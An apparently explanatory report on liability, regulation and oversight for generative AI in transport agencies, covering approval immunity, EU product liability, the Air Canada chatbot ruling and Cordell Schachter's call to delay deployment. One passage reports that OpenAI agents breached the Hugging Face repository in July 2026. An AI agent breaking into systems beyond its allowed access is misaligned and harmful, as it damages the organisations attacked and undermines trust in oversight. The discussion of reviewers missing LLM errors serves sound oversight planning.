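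The agency may still avoid liability. California, for example, protects public bodies from liability for a dangerous road design if someone with authority to approve it did so in advance and a reasonable official could have approved it. This gives agencies a legal reason to keep a named person in the approval process, but the protection depends more on the approval than on how well that person checked the design. An injured driver's lawyer would argue that no reasonable official would approve a yellow-light time without knowing the speed.

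The agency could then try to recover money from the supplier. Contracts often limit what a software company has to pay, and the company would point out that the agency promised to review every output. New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let an injured person claim directly from the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence, but the person must still show that the defect caused the injury. That could be difficult if an engineer also changed the plan.

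Responsibility is simpler when no expert checks the AI's output before it reaches the public. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same argument would probably not protect a transport agency whose chatbot told residents that a closed evacuation route was open.

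Liability rules encourage care, but they work slowly. By the time a badly designed curve causes a crash, the engineer may have retired and the software company may have closed.

### Should agencies wait for regulation?

Cordell Schachter, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Transportation, wants agencies to keep generative AI out of transport operations until laws require LLM companies to build adequate guardrails for systems on which lives depend. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Hurry up and Wait to Deploy Generative AI in Transportation*, he also urges agencies to learn about the technology quickly and experiment with it safely. He would perhaps allow it in back-office work, if agencies deal with the risks and it serves them better than their current systems.

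He lists seven kinds of harm: loss of privacy, fake official messages, weaker cybersecurity, lost jobs, wider inequality, financial instability and a warmer climate. Most of these concern society as a whole, and a better check on yellow-light times would not prevent them. Two are directly relevant to road safety. A fake emergency message could send people towards a hazard, and attackers could use AI to break into control systems. As an example of the second, he cites OpenAI agents that breached the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

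Schachter also asks what happens if an AI supplier fails or sharply raises its prices. An agency that depends on one company could lose a service it no longer knows how to run by hand. Safety tests do not address this risk, because a model that passes every test can still become unavailable.

The NSA calls for "balanced integration", in which operators add AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, keep a person involved in critical decisions and install failsafes. Agencies can start meeting these conditions today. Waiting also has drawbacks, because outdated signal plans and controllers that don't account for slow pedestrians stay in use.

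Schachter and the cybersecurity agencies disagree less than his title suggests. Both would keep an LLM from making safety decisions at a junction today, but would allow some use of it in the office. They differ mainly over the control room, where an LLM might propose a diversion for an operator to approve.

That choice depends partly on whether regulation would provide what is missing. The AI Act comes closest to the law Schachter wants, but it sets no maximum error rate and may not cover smaller cities. An agency that waited for it would still have to build its own checks and keep its closure records up to date.

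Supervised use can fail because reviewers may miss the LLM's mistakes. Having a person check every output is a poor reason to ignore Schachter's advice until the agency has planted errors and measured how many its reviewers catch. In the meantime, it can run the LLM in shadow operation, so staff can gain the experience he wants them to have without drivers seeing a wrong sign.
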